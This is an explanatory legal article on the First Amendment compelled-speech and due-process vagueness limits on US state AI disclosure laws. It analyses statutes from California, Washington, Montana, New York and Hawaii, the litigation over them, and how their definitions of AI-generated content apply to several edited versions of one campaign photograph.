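# Constitutional limits on AI disclosure laws in the United States: vagueness and compelled speech

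## What are AI disclosure laws, and which parts of the Constitution limit them?

An AI disclosure law requires a person or company to tell others something about artificial intelligence, such as that a program made a picture, that software is answering in a chat window, or what data a developer used to build a system. State legislatures are writing these disclosure mandates quickly. The law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) counted 13 states that had enacted or substantially updated AI laws between an earlier edition of its newsletter and the April 2026 edition. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots alone in 2026.

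Two parts of the Constitution limit AI disclosure laws. Courts read the First Amendment's protection of free speech to restrict compelled speech, which is speech that the government forces someone to make. The due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires laws that people can understand and follow. A law that fails this requirement is void for vagueness.

### Four kinds of mandate

The mandates differ mainly in where the required statement appears. Some require a manifest disclosure, a label on content that a viewer can see or hear. New York, for example, requires advertisers to disclose their use of "synthetic performers", computer-generated people who appear in an advertisement, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Chatbot laws require the statement in the conversation itself. Washington's HB 2225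 requires companion chatbots, which maintain a social or emotional relationship with a user, to identify themselves as non-human, according to the startup advocacy group Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*.

A latent disclosure is a mark or metadata inside a file that software can read but viewers don't notice. California has amended its AI Transparency Act to require large online platforms to provide provenance data, a record of where a file came from. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) lists January 1, 2027 as the start date. Other laws require developers to publish facts about how they built a system, rather than disclosures in its output. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes one such law in detail, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of their training data,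 including its general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material.

A disclosure law can also take the form of a ban with an exception for labeled media. Hawaii's Act 191 prohibited people from recklessly spreading "materially deceptive media" during election season, roughly meaning altered or synthetic media that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It exempted media that carried a prescribed disclaimer, so someone with such a video could label it, not post it, or risk prosecution. The law's text appears in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's order in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026).

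### Why a duty to speak raises a First Amendment question

The First Amendment forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and through the Fourteenth Amendment it binds the states as well as Congress. Requiring a label can limit that freedom even when speakers can still say everything they wanted to say, because deciding what to leave out is part of speaking. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) traced this principle to the Court's 1974 ruling on a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. The law did not stop newspapers from printing anything, but the Court struck it down because it forced them to print what their editors would otherwise have left out.

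Companies have this protection too. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that a government regulates a company's speech when it makes the company publish information about its products. Courts usually treat a law that prescribes what someone must say as content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. In *Another year, another session of AI overregulation*, the free speech group FIRE objects that required labels turn people who make lawful AI-generated expression into "government mouthpieces". It also argues that laws against fraud and defamation already cover the harms. Supporters of disclosure reply that the public should have basic facts about systems that play a growing part in public life. They can also point to the courts' long practice of reviewing cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat leniently.

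So the conclusion that a mandate compels speech only opens the case. The court must then decide how good a reason the government needs, and it has four tests to choose from. From lenient to strict, they are:

- *Zauderer* review, which allows required commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome.
- The *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech (advertising and other speech closely tied to a transaction), under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
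- Exacting scrutiny, the test for election disclosure, which demands a substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, with narrow tailoring.
- Strict scrutiny, under which a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

Courts uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer* review but few laws of any kind under strict scrutiny, so the parties in these cases devote much of their argument to which test applies.

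### Why the law must also be clear

Under the due process clause, which applies to all kinds of laws and not only those about speech, no state may "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Because a fine takes property and a jail term takes liberty, a state must give people fair warning of what can lead to either. Clear wording also restrains officials, who could otherwise enforce a vague law against people they dislike and ignore it for everyone else. Courts require more clarity when a law affects speech, since people who cannot tell what is legal tend to say less.

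A disclosure law can raise a compelled speech problem without being vague. Suppose a state requires every poster containing a picture from an image generator to carry, across half its surface, the words "A machine made this picture and it may mislead you." Printers would know exactly what to do, so a vagueness claim would fail. But a compelled speech claim would be strong, because the law takes half of the poster for a warning that the artist may think is false.

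Now suppose the legislature revises the law to require only the letters "AI" in a corner of any poster made "with significant help from AI". This imposes almost no burden, but it is unclear whether the law covers a designer whose phone sharpened the photograph automatically, or one who asked a chatbot for the slogan. The vagueness claim is now the strong one, because two inspectors could disagree about the same poster without either misreading the statute.

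Fixing a disclosure law's vagueness can make its compelled-speech problem worse. If the legislature replaces "significant help from AI" with "any help from software", the law becomes clear but requires a label on nearly every poster in the state. Drafters have to solve both problems at once. Judges can decide them separately, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did when it treated speech and vagueness as distinct claims and ruled against Act 191 on both.

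### Who may sue, and when

A plaintiff can challenge a disclosure law before being fined under it. Federal courts decide only real disputes, so the plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy, but the injury can be a future one. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, plaintiffs who sue before enforcement must show that they intend to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that the statute forbids it, and that they face a credible threat of prosecution.

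The court in the Hawaii case applied this test. One plaintiff, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI-generated images of Governor Josh Green, including one of him holding a sign that reads "Satire and parody require labels." O'Brien was unwilling to attach the required disclaimer, so she planned not to post the images. The state argued that someone who stays silent faces no threat of prosecution. The court disagreed, because self-censorship is itself the injury in such cases. It also noted that the state had never promised not to enforce the act against the plaintiffs, and that candidates and voter groups could also sue under it.

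Companies often sue through a trade association. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, has brought many of the cases that now set the procedure for these lawsuits, most of them about social media. In one of them, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said that an association may sue for its members if the members could sue on their own, the case fits the association's purpose, and the members do not need to take part individually. It is less settled whether an association may also assert the rights of its members' users, a question the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska left open in *NetChoice v. Hilgers* (2026).

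### Facial and as-applied challenges

A person can challenge a law as invalid in its application to them (an as-applied challenge) or as invalid in general (a facial challenge). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the two differ mainly in how broad a remedy the challenger wants, and a broader remedy requires more proof. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger must ordinarily show that the law would be valid under no set of circumstances, or that it lacks any plainly legitimate scope.

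First Amendment cases have a more forgiving rule, called overbreadth. A court may strike down a law that has some valid uses if it applies to too much protected speech in comparison. This lets a plaintiff injured by the law also defend the speech of people who are not in court.

*Moody* concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms remove, rank and label posts, and required them to explain removals to users. The lower courts had focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the U.S. Supreme Court set aside both appeals decisions because neither court had considered the laws' other applications. In a facial challenge, a judge must first establish everything the law covers and whom it binds, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment. The law falls only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. For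 a duty to explain or disclose, the judge must ask, for each covered service, whether the disclosure unduly burdens expression. The Court explained that it makes facial challenges hard to win because they often rest on speculation about how officials will enforce a law, and because they can stop a law before a state has had the chance to apply it validly.

A broad AI label law raises this question because one sentence of the statute might cover a feature film, a property listing and a campaign video, and the answer could differ for each. The challenger has to build the record of these applications. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a 2026 case over California's children's design code, an appeals panel threw out an injunction because NetChoice had not catalogued what the statute regulated and whose conduct it covered.

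Plaintiffs have two ways around this difficulty. One is to challenge a law only as it applies to particular parties. After a Mississippi case was sent back for reconsideration under *Moody*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi blocked the state's law only as applied to certain NetChoice members. Even a narrow challenge can come too early. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), which involved a different California law from the earlier case of the same name, the Ninth Circuit upheld an as-applied challenge to a rule on displaying "like" counts but refused to consider one to an age-verification duty that would not begin until 2027.

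The other way is to argue that the court need not do the weighing, because the law has the same defect in every application. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument for viewpoint-based laws, which favour one side of a subject over another. It is unclear whether the argument also works for laws that are only content-based. The Hawaii plaintiffs made this argument, but the court did the weighing anyway as a precaution.

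### What a preliminary injunction decides

Because litigation takes years and a mandate may take effect in weeks, challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case continues. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska lists four factors for a judge to consider: the threat of irreparable harm to the challenger, the balance between that harm and the harm an injunction would do to others, the challenger's likelihood of success, and the public interest. In speech cases, the likelihood of success often determines whether the judge grants the injunction. In that court's circuit, a challenger seeking to block a state law must be "likely to prevail", a higher bar than having a fair chance.

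When a judge rules on a preliminary injunction, the judge predicts who will win, early in the case and often on a thin record. The ruling does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. When a federal judge declined in March 2026 to block California's training-data law at the request of the AI company xAI, the judge also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end, as Sokhansanj and Arnold report. The Hawaii ruling carries more weight because it was a summary judgment, which a court grants when no material facts are in dispute, and it came with a permanent injunction.

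### Whom an injunction protects

Until recently, a single plaintiff could sometimes obtain a universal injunction, an order that stopped the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that such injunctions likely exceed the power Congress gave federal courts in the Judiciary Act of 1789. A court may order no more than what gives the plaintiffs complete relief. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025) repeats the Court's example of an order to stop a noisy nuisance, which also benefits the plaintiff's neighbours, though only the plaintiff can go back to court to enforce it. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that constitutional guarantees would become "meaningful in name only" for people who had not sued.

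*CASA* concerned a presidential order on citizenship, but its reasoning is about the powers of federal courts, so it should also limit suits against state attorneys general. It left open some routes to wider relief, including class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue for everyone in the same position. Giving even one plaintiff complete relief may also require a broad order. For example, if a law makes platforms label their users' posts, an order protecting one user achieves little while the state can still fine the platform.

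Court orders blocking state laws have so far differed in whom they protect. A Louisiana social media law is blocked only for certain NetChoice members, while the Hawaii order bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 without limiting that protection to the plaintiffs. A company outside a lawsuit therefore has to read the order before it drops a label. Even if a court rules that a law is invalid on its face, that company may still have to comply until it sues in its own name.

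## Where does "AI-generated" begin in the statutes?

Anyone subject to a disclosure mandate must first determine whether what they are about to publish counts as AI-generated. American law has no common definition, and the answer for a single picture can depend on the state, the kind of publication and even the popularity of the app that made it. Legislatures have tied the duty to disclose to five facts: which tool someone used, how much the tool changed, how the result appears to a viewer, what the speaker knew or intended, and how large the tool's provider is. Most statutes combine several of these.

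### Definitions of AI exclude very little

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended the state's AI Transparency Act, defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system of varying autonomy that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" capable of influencing a physical or virtual environment. The wording closely follows a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted for AI policy in general. That definition doesn't help distinguish a fake photograph from a retouched one. A phone camera that infers a sharper picture from a blurred one satisfies every part of it, as do many spam filters and spelling correctors.

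Other states use different words with much the same result. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8420-A* (2025), now the state's law on synthetic performers in advertising, uses an older definition that covers machines that pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) limits the term to machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data. That excludes programs that follow hand-written rules, but it usually still covers a phone's sharpening software, because most such software learned from data.

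Statutes about media therefore add a narrower term, generative AI. California defines it as a system that can generate "derived synthetic content" resembling its training data. Montana's definition covers any AI system that can generate "novel" images, video, audio or text from prompts or other data that a person supplies. Washington's covers images, audio and video but not text. New York's covers only "self-supervised" models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of raw data instead of from examples that people have labeled. That is an odd criterion for a disclosure law, because people looking at a picture wouldn't care how the model was trained. Many image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, so a lawyer could dispute whether they are self-supervised.

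Even the narrower term doesn't clearly exclude the phone. Sharpening software fills in detail that the camera's sensor never recorded by imitating the photographs it was trained on, and an engineer could fairly call that generating synthetic content. The dividing line has to come from the rest of the statute, mostly from its verbs and exclusions.

### Which tool made it

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), which became operative on August 2, 2026, comes closest to a rule based only on the tool used, regardless of whether a picture could fool anyone. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the state's plan as having three steps: label all generative AI content "fake", label much of the real content "real", and show the labels prominently online. Under that plan, an AI-generated picture needs a label whether it shows a sunset or a riot.

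The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) is less consistent about what the tool must have done. It requires large providers to offer users the option of a manifest disclosure on content "created or altered" by the provider's system. It also requires a latent disclosure hidden in the file, which the summary at the head of AB 853 describes as applying to AI-generated content "created by" the system, with no mention of alteration. The duty on large platforms to show provenance data refers to content "generated or substantially altered" by generative AI. The act's list of definitions covers neither "altered" nor "substantially altered".

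If someone uploads a real photograph and has an AI tool change the color of a tie, the provider must offer the visible label. Whether it must also add the hidden mark, or latent disclosure, depends on whether the system "created" the new file or only altered an old one. One argument for requiring the mark is that, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, it must include the time and date of the content's "creation or alteration", which would make little sense if altered files never carried one. A cautious provider will probably mark every file its system produces, since software can do this automatically and the mark doesn't spoil the picture.

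New York's synthetic performer law also starts with a tool, but its list of tools is so broad that it hardly limits the definition. A synthetic performer is a digital asset created, reproduced or modified by computer with "generative artificial intelligence or a software algorithm". Every image editor runs software algorithms, and so did the programs that animated film crowds decades ago. The definition is narrower because the asset must also be intended to give the impression of a human performer, and viewers must not be able to recognize it as any identifiable real performer. The law has been in force since June 2026, as reported in Associated Press' *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (2026), and the label it requires states that the performer is synthetic, without attributing this to AI.

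Rules based on the tools used are easier to follow because a publisher usually knows, or can find out, what software it used, and doesn't have to guess how strangers will interpret the result. But these rules cover trivial edits unless drafters exempt them, and they miss identical fakes made with older software. They also become less useful as companies build generative features into cameras and word processors. "Made with AI" comes to describe most of what people publish, so readers learn very little from the label.

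### How much the tool changed

Many legislatures have tried to exclude trivial edits with an adverb such as "substantially." The California Legislature's *AB2355* requires a political committee to disclose that an advertisement was "generated or substantially altered" using artificial intelligence. According to AGORA's *California AB 2355 (2024), Section 8*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, immaterial changes such as cosmetic adjustments or resizing are not substantial alterations. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission enforces the disclosure rule and can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

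For harder cases, an earlier draft of the California Legislature's *AB2355* is informative because it defined alteration by its effect. It covered AI-made media if a reasonable person would wrongly take it for authentic, and altered media if a reasonable person would have a "fundamentally different understanding" of it after comparing it with the unaltered version. On this reading, whether media is "substantially" altered depends little on how many pixels changed.

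Washington's HB 1170 is the most detailed attempt to define how much AI involvement counts. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on February 1, 2027. It requires large providers to include provenance data in images, video and audio that their systems have "created or materially altered". A material alteration is "a significant change that substantially alters the data in content". The act excludes minor modifications that don't significantly change the perceived content or meaning, and lists them: changes to brightness, contrast or color, sharpening, saturating, filters, resizing, scaling, cropping, format conversion, resampling, denoising and the removal of background noise from audio. It also excludes systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression.

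Engineers can check an editing feature against the list. But the definition considers changes to both the data and the meaning, and an edit can greatly change one while barely changing the other. Turning a color photograph gray is on the list of minor changes, although it alters nearly every pixel. Putting a small pistol in someone's hand completely changes what the picture means but alters perhaps one pixel in a hundred. That edit is plainly outside the exclusion, yet a provider could argue that it never "substantially alters the data" in the first place. A court would probably reject that argument because it would defeat the purpose of the act, but the wording allows it. The phrase "applying filters" is also unclear. It once meant adding a warmer tint, and many apps now use it for effects that age a face or replace it.

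New York's proposed law for newsrooms uses the word "substantially", rather than a list, to set its threshold for labeling. The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous label on news content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" through generative AI. *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that the legislature passed the bill in June 2026 with the backing of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America. The governor had not yet acted on it as of October 1. Earlier versions also regulated human oversight of AI and the protection of sources, but according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, the final bill covers only labels. Nearly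 everything it would do therefore depends on the word "substantially", which it does not define.

R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom*, an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that editors would have to guess whether ordinary uses of AI like transcription, translation and summarizing make a story "AI-generated." The piece cites a 2023 survey in which about 70 percent of journalists said their organizations already used generative AI for tasks such as transcribing interviews and drafting headlines. Transcription looks like the weakest of its examples, because the machine only records what a person has said. Summaries are harder to classify. If a chatbot drafts ten paragraphs and an editor rewrites eight, one could measure the AI's share by the words that survive, by who chose the facts, or by who wrote the first draft, and reach a different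 result each time.

The bill's only exemption, for content "eligible for copyright registration," doesn't settle this. Federal guidance allows copyright in works that contain AI material if they also reflect enough human authorship, which officials judge case by case. In effect, the exemption depends on how much the person contributed rather than how much the machine did. That is a sensible test for a news story, and copyright law at least has a body of decisions on it. R Street objects that a newsroom would have to apply the test to every article, image and broadcast segment, and would find it safer to label everything or stop using AI. This objection is strongest for work that mixes human and AI contributions, since a story produced entirely by one or the other poses no such difficulty.

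### What a viewer would believe

Election laws tend to define the content they cover by whether it would fool the audience. California's AB 2839 regulates "materially deceptive content". The definition, as quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covers audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified digitally, so that a reasonable person would mistake it for "an authentic record" of what it depicts. In law, the reasonable person is an imagined ordinary member of the public, and a judge or jury has to decide how that person would react. The definition doesn't depend on the use of AI. Levi, Rosen and colleagues (2024) point out in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* that AB 2839 doesn't explicitly mention AI, although AI deepfakes clearly prompted it.

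Montana's SB 25 combines almost every approach in one statute. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), "AI-generated content" is content that generative AI has "substantially created or modified" in a way that materially alters the meaning a reasonable person takes from it. The definition excludes content that AI has "minimally edited, adjusted, or enhanced" without such an effect. A "deepfake" must also appear to show someone saying or doing something that never happened, or give a "fundamentally different understanding" from the one a reasonable person would get from the original.

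Montana's definition of a deepfake covers AI-generated content and also "synthetic media", meaning a realistic but false image or recording of a person made with generative AI "or other digital technology". It therefore includes fakes made with ordinary editing software. The definition of synthetic media lacks the exclusion for minimal edits found in the definition of AI-generated content. This may not matter much in practice, because a trivial edit would rarely give anyone a fundamentally different understanding.

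A test of this kind targets deception, the harm legislators usually have in mind, and it doesn't go out of date when the software changes. It also exempts trivial edits without having to list them. But speakers must predict before publishing how other people will react, and audiences differ. Followers of a comedy account know that its pictures are jokes, while someone who receives a copy from a cousin may not. Montana's comparison with the original is even harder to apply, because most viewers will never see the original. The campaign, and later the judge, must imagine the same person looking at both pictures and decide whether the two impressions differ fundamentally. Whether such wording is unconstitutionally vague is a separate question, but even where it is clear enough to enforce, it shifts part of the decision about what the law covers from the drafter to the speaker.

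### What the speaker knew or intended

A rule that depends only on content can penalize people who didn't know they were publishing a fake. New York's synthetic performer law avoids this by requiring "actual knowledge" that the advertisement contains a synthetic performer. An advertiser whose agency hid the fact is not liable, and neither are the newspapers, broadcasters and streaming services that run the advertisement. But the knowledge requirement gives an advertiser who would rather not label a reason not to ask its agency whether a performer is synthetic.

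Montana closes that gap. The Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) covers sponsors who "knew or should have known" that a communication was a deepfake, so careless campaigns are liable as well as dishonest ones. The state must also show an intent to injure the reputation of the candidate or party, or otherwise to deceive a voter. This requirement helps innocent sponsors, but it is part of the definition of a deepfake, which doesn't specify whose intent counts. If a campaign buys a clip from a stranger, a prosecutor might have to prove the stranger's intent and that the campaign should have realized it.

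New York's FAIR bill has no knowledge requirement. A small newspaper that prints an agency photograph in good faith would violate it if the picture turned out to be substantially AI-made and ineligible for copyright. The attorney general could obtain an injunction without proving harm, and a court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for each later one.

### How large the provider is

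The California and Washington provenance acts put their main duties only on large companies that build AI systems. California's act covers a provider whose publicly accessible system has more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. Washington's act uses the same number but counts only users. Neither act requires a person who posts a picture to know anything or to predict anyone's reaction.

A threshold spares small developers the cost, and it is easier to check than someone's intent. But it makes the absence of a mark hard to interpret. If a generator with three million users and one with thirty thousand produce identical pictures, only the larger generator's picture must carry provenance data. A viewer who has learned to look for the mark may then trust the other picture too much. TechInformed reports that California's Senate Bill 1000 would remove the threshold, along with the duty to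 offer a visible label. On August 10, 2026, the bill was waiting for an Assembly vote and needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

### One photograph under eight rules

Five versions of one picture illustrate the differences. The original is a real photograph of a candidate for the state legislature standing in a parking lot. In (a), the phone's AI sharpens the picture. In (b), an AI tool replaces the parking lot with the front of the county courthouse. In (c), someone uses generative fill, a feature that paints a requested object into a selected area, to put an envelope of cash in the candidate's hand. In (d), an image generator makes the whole scene, including the envelope, from a written prompt. In (e), a designer uses ordinary editing software to paste in the envelope from another photograph.

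In the table's example, the candidate's opponent runs the picture in a paid advertisement a month before voting starts, knows how it was made, and hopes voters will believe it. The AI tools come from a provider with several million users. For the FAIR bill, the example is instead a news site that publishes the picture as news. The table applies each rule as written, even if a court has blocked it, and it uses the version of the FAIR bill that the legislature passed. AB 2839 and SB 25 have both drawn lawsuits.

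| Rule | (a) Sharpened by phone | (b) AI background | (c) Envelope by generative fill | (d) Fully generated | (e) Envelope by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 942, latent disclosure | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No |
| California SB 942, optional manifest disclosure | Unclear | Provider must offer it | Provider must offer it | Provider must offer it | No |
| Washington HB 1170, provenance data | No | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
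| California AB 2355, political ads | No | Probably not | Probably | Yes | No |
| California AB 2839, deceptive election content | No | Possibly | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Montana SB 25, deepfakes | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York synthetic performer law | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York FAIR News Act (bill) | No | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | No |

The entries for AB 2355 are based on the assumption that "substantially altered" kept the meaning it had in the earlier draft. The entries for AB 2839 show whether the law covers the picture at all, because the law is mainly a ban and a label exempts only certain content, such as satire.

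The courthouse and envelope examples show that a test based on how much of a picture was changed can give a very different result from one based on the change's effect. The new courthouse background replaces most of the picture, so Washington requires the provider to mark it, but Montana probably requires no label because a voter learns nothing very different about the candidate. The envelope covers a tiny area but makes an ordinary portrait look like evidence of a bribe, so Montana's law clearly applies. There is a good argument that Washington's law applies too, but this is less certain, for the reason given above about data and meaning. Whether AB 2839 covers the courthouse picture is a closer question than it looks. The picture falsely appears to be an authentic record, since the candidate never stood there, but it would be hard to show that it harms the candidate.

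Versions (c) and (e) can look the same to a voter, but only AB 2839 and SB 25 treat them alike, because neither law depends on the use of AI. Both laws apply only to digital methods, so a montage made in a darkroom with scissors and glue would arguably fall outside them. Under AB 2355, the opponent can avoid the label by paying a designer for an hour's work. That is hard to defend if the aim is to protect voters from false pictures, but easier if the aim is to deal with the volume of fakes, since a designer can make a few in a day and the software can make thousands.

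Under Montana's wide definition, even a deepfake made without AI needs a disclaimer that mentions AI. A sponsor may run a deepfake if it adds a prescribed statement that the image "has been significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and falsely appears to be authentic or truthful. The first half of that statement is untrue for version (e), because the designer used no AI. The opponent must print something false about how the picture was made, leave the picture out, or break the law. A label that read "digitally altered" would have avoided this, and it is surprising that the legislature didn't use one, given that it deliberately wrote "other digital technology" into the definition.

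New York's synthetic performer law requires no label on any of the versions, because it applies to sellers of property and services and the candidate is an identifiable person. A shampoo company that used the same generator to invent a smiling customer would need a label. The FAIR bill is about who made the news and has little to do with whether a picture is true. Versions (b) and (c) begin with a human photographer's work, so the picture as a whole probably remains eligible for copyright and needs no label under the bill, however misleading the envelope is.

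### Satire, news and creative work

The exclusions for minor edits cover material that hardly anyone would want labeled, but the exemptions for satire and creative work can cover material that is entirely artificial and quite convincing.

Montana exempts any deepfake that "constitutes satire or parody", without requiring a label. AB 2839 exempts satire only if it carries a disclosure that it has been manipulated. Because both definitions depend on what viewers would believe, a satire exemption matters only for jokes that a reasonable person might mistake for fact. A picture of the candidate riding a dragon already falls outside both definitions, but a deadpan fake interview falls within them, so its author needs the exemption. In Montana, that author must persuade a court that the interview is satire even though reasonable people could have believed it.

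New York's synthetic performer law exempts advertisements for films, television programs, video games and similar expressive works if they use the synthetic performer in a way "consistent with its use in the expressive work". A trailer can show the film's computer-generated villain without a label. If the studio uses a computer-generated moviegoer to praise the film, the exemption shouldn't apply, since that character doesn't appear in the film. The law also exempts audio advertisements and advertisements that use AI only to translate a human performer's speech into another language. The California and Washington acts exclude some entertainment services. California's exclusion covers products that provide only video games, television, streaming, movies or interactive experiences that users did not generate. Washington's covers products that provide only video game or interactive experiences,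 and extends to online shopping.

News organizations need to show fakes to report on them. Montana lets broadcasters and websites include a deepfake in a genuine newscast, interview or documentary if they clearly acknowledge, through context or a disclaimer, that it may be AI-made and may not accurately represent the person shown. An anchor who introduces a clip as a fake has probably done enough, but a campaign's label must use the prescribed words, in bold type of at least 12 points in print, across at least 4 percent of the picture's height on video, and for at least eight seconds in audio.

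## When is a disclosure law too vague to enforce?

Most of the definitions above leave some hard cases unresolved, but that alone does not make a law void. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court upheld an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session, even though the ordinance set no decibel limit. The Court reasoned that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language, and that people can judge a disturbance by its effect on lessons.

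A law is void if it fails to give fair notice or to protect against arbitrary enforcement. A Cincinnati ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and act in a way that was "annoying" to passers-by failed on both counts. The Court struck it down in *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971) because different things annoy different people, so neither the group nor the police officer had any standard to apply.

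### Courts demand more clarity from some laws than from others

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop challenged an Illinois village's rule requiring a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule and explained that the Constitution tolerates more vagueness in some kinds of law than in others. Courts are more lenient with economic regulation, because businesses can read the rules in advance and ask officials what they mean. They are also more lenient with civil penalties than with criminal ones, because a mistake has less severe consequences. They are strictest with laws that may inhibit speech.

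AI disclosure laws fall at different points on this scale. A duty to publish facts about a software product looks like economic regulation, although it also compels a company to speak. A ban on unlabeled election media gets the strictest review if it carries criminal penalties, because it also restricts speech.

*Reno v. ACLU* (1997) is an example of that stricter treatment. Congress had made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online. It did not define the word, and it used a different phrase, "patently offensive", in a neighboring provision. Speakers couldn't tell how the two terms related, or whether a serious discussion of birth control was legal. The Court struck down the provisions under the First Amendment, partly because of this uncertainty, and left the due process question undecided. Unclear wording can therefore count against a speech law under due process and also as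 a sign that the law restricts more speech than it needs to.

Enforcement can also fail because a rule was announced too late. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the federal broadcasting regulator had found two networks in violation for airing brief swearing and nudity. The broadcasts took place before the agency announced that such brief moments could be indecent, so the Supreme Court set aside its orders for lack of fair notice. The Court did not decide whether the new policy was itself too vague.

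If a law clearly covers someone's conduct, that person cannot challenge it as vague because it is unclear how it applies to others. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court applied this rule even to speech. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of groups on the government's terrorist list how to settle disputes peacefully through international law, and the ban on providing "training" plainly covered that. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), merchants wanted to post a cash price and a surcharge for credit cards. New York law clearly prohibited this, so their vagueness claim failed, although the Court agreed that the law regulated speech.

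To sue before enforcement, challengers must show that the law arguably covers what they plan to do, but under this rule, the more clearly it does, the weaker their vagueness claim. For example, a studio that publishes a video made entirely from a prompt can't argue that the law is vague because a photographer whose phone sharpens pictures automatically couldn't tell whether it applies to them.

### What can rescue loose wording

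In *Hoffman Estates*, the Court noted that a knowledge requirement can reduce vagueness, especially when the problem is a lack of notice. New York's rule on synthetic performers does this by requiring actual knowledge. Weaker knowledge requirements give less protection. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes a statute that covers anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that an item is a deepfake. Under that wording, people can be liable for what they failed to notice.

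A knowledge requirement helps speakers who are unsure of the facts, but not those who are unsure what the law means. Monforton and Schulman (2026), in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, argue this on behalf of the political committee and former legislator challenging Montana's deepfake law. They cite *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), in which the Supreme Court struck down vague loyalty oaths for public employees in Washington State, even though the state argued that the law reached only knowing conduct. Their argument is sound because a campaign can know exactly how an editor made a picture and still not know whether a judge will decide that it gives a "fundamentally different understanding" from the original.

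A list of factors or examples directly clarifies what a law's terms mean. Washington's list of minor edits includes cropping and resizing, so a company knows that those don't count and can infer how to treat edits that the legislature didn't list. For example, a new tool that straightens a tilted horizon resembles cropping much more than replacing a face.

Agency guidance can help too, but only if it comes before the speech, which it did not in Montana. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a political committee altered photos of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates filed complaints, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee that he was investigating. According to the committee's lawyers, in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI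 Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*, he accepted that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts, on the eve of the injunction hearing in August 2026, after the primary election.

The commissioner investigated the complaints and rejected them, so the state could fairly say that the process worked. But an investigation that lasts past election day can discourage a speaker almost as much as a fine. The outcome was also hard to predict because the statute doesn't define satire. The state borrowed a definition from copyright law that depends on whether a work imitates something "for comic effect or ridicule", and Monforton and Schulman object that this "lie[s] in the eye of the beholder."

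A state's lawyers sometimes offer a narrower reading of a law in court, but a federal judge can't rewrite a state statute to make it constitutional. Hawaii argued that its Act 191 covered only advertisements that plainly appeal for votes. The court rejected that reading because the statute's definition was clearly broader.

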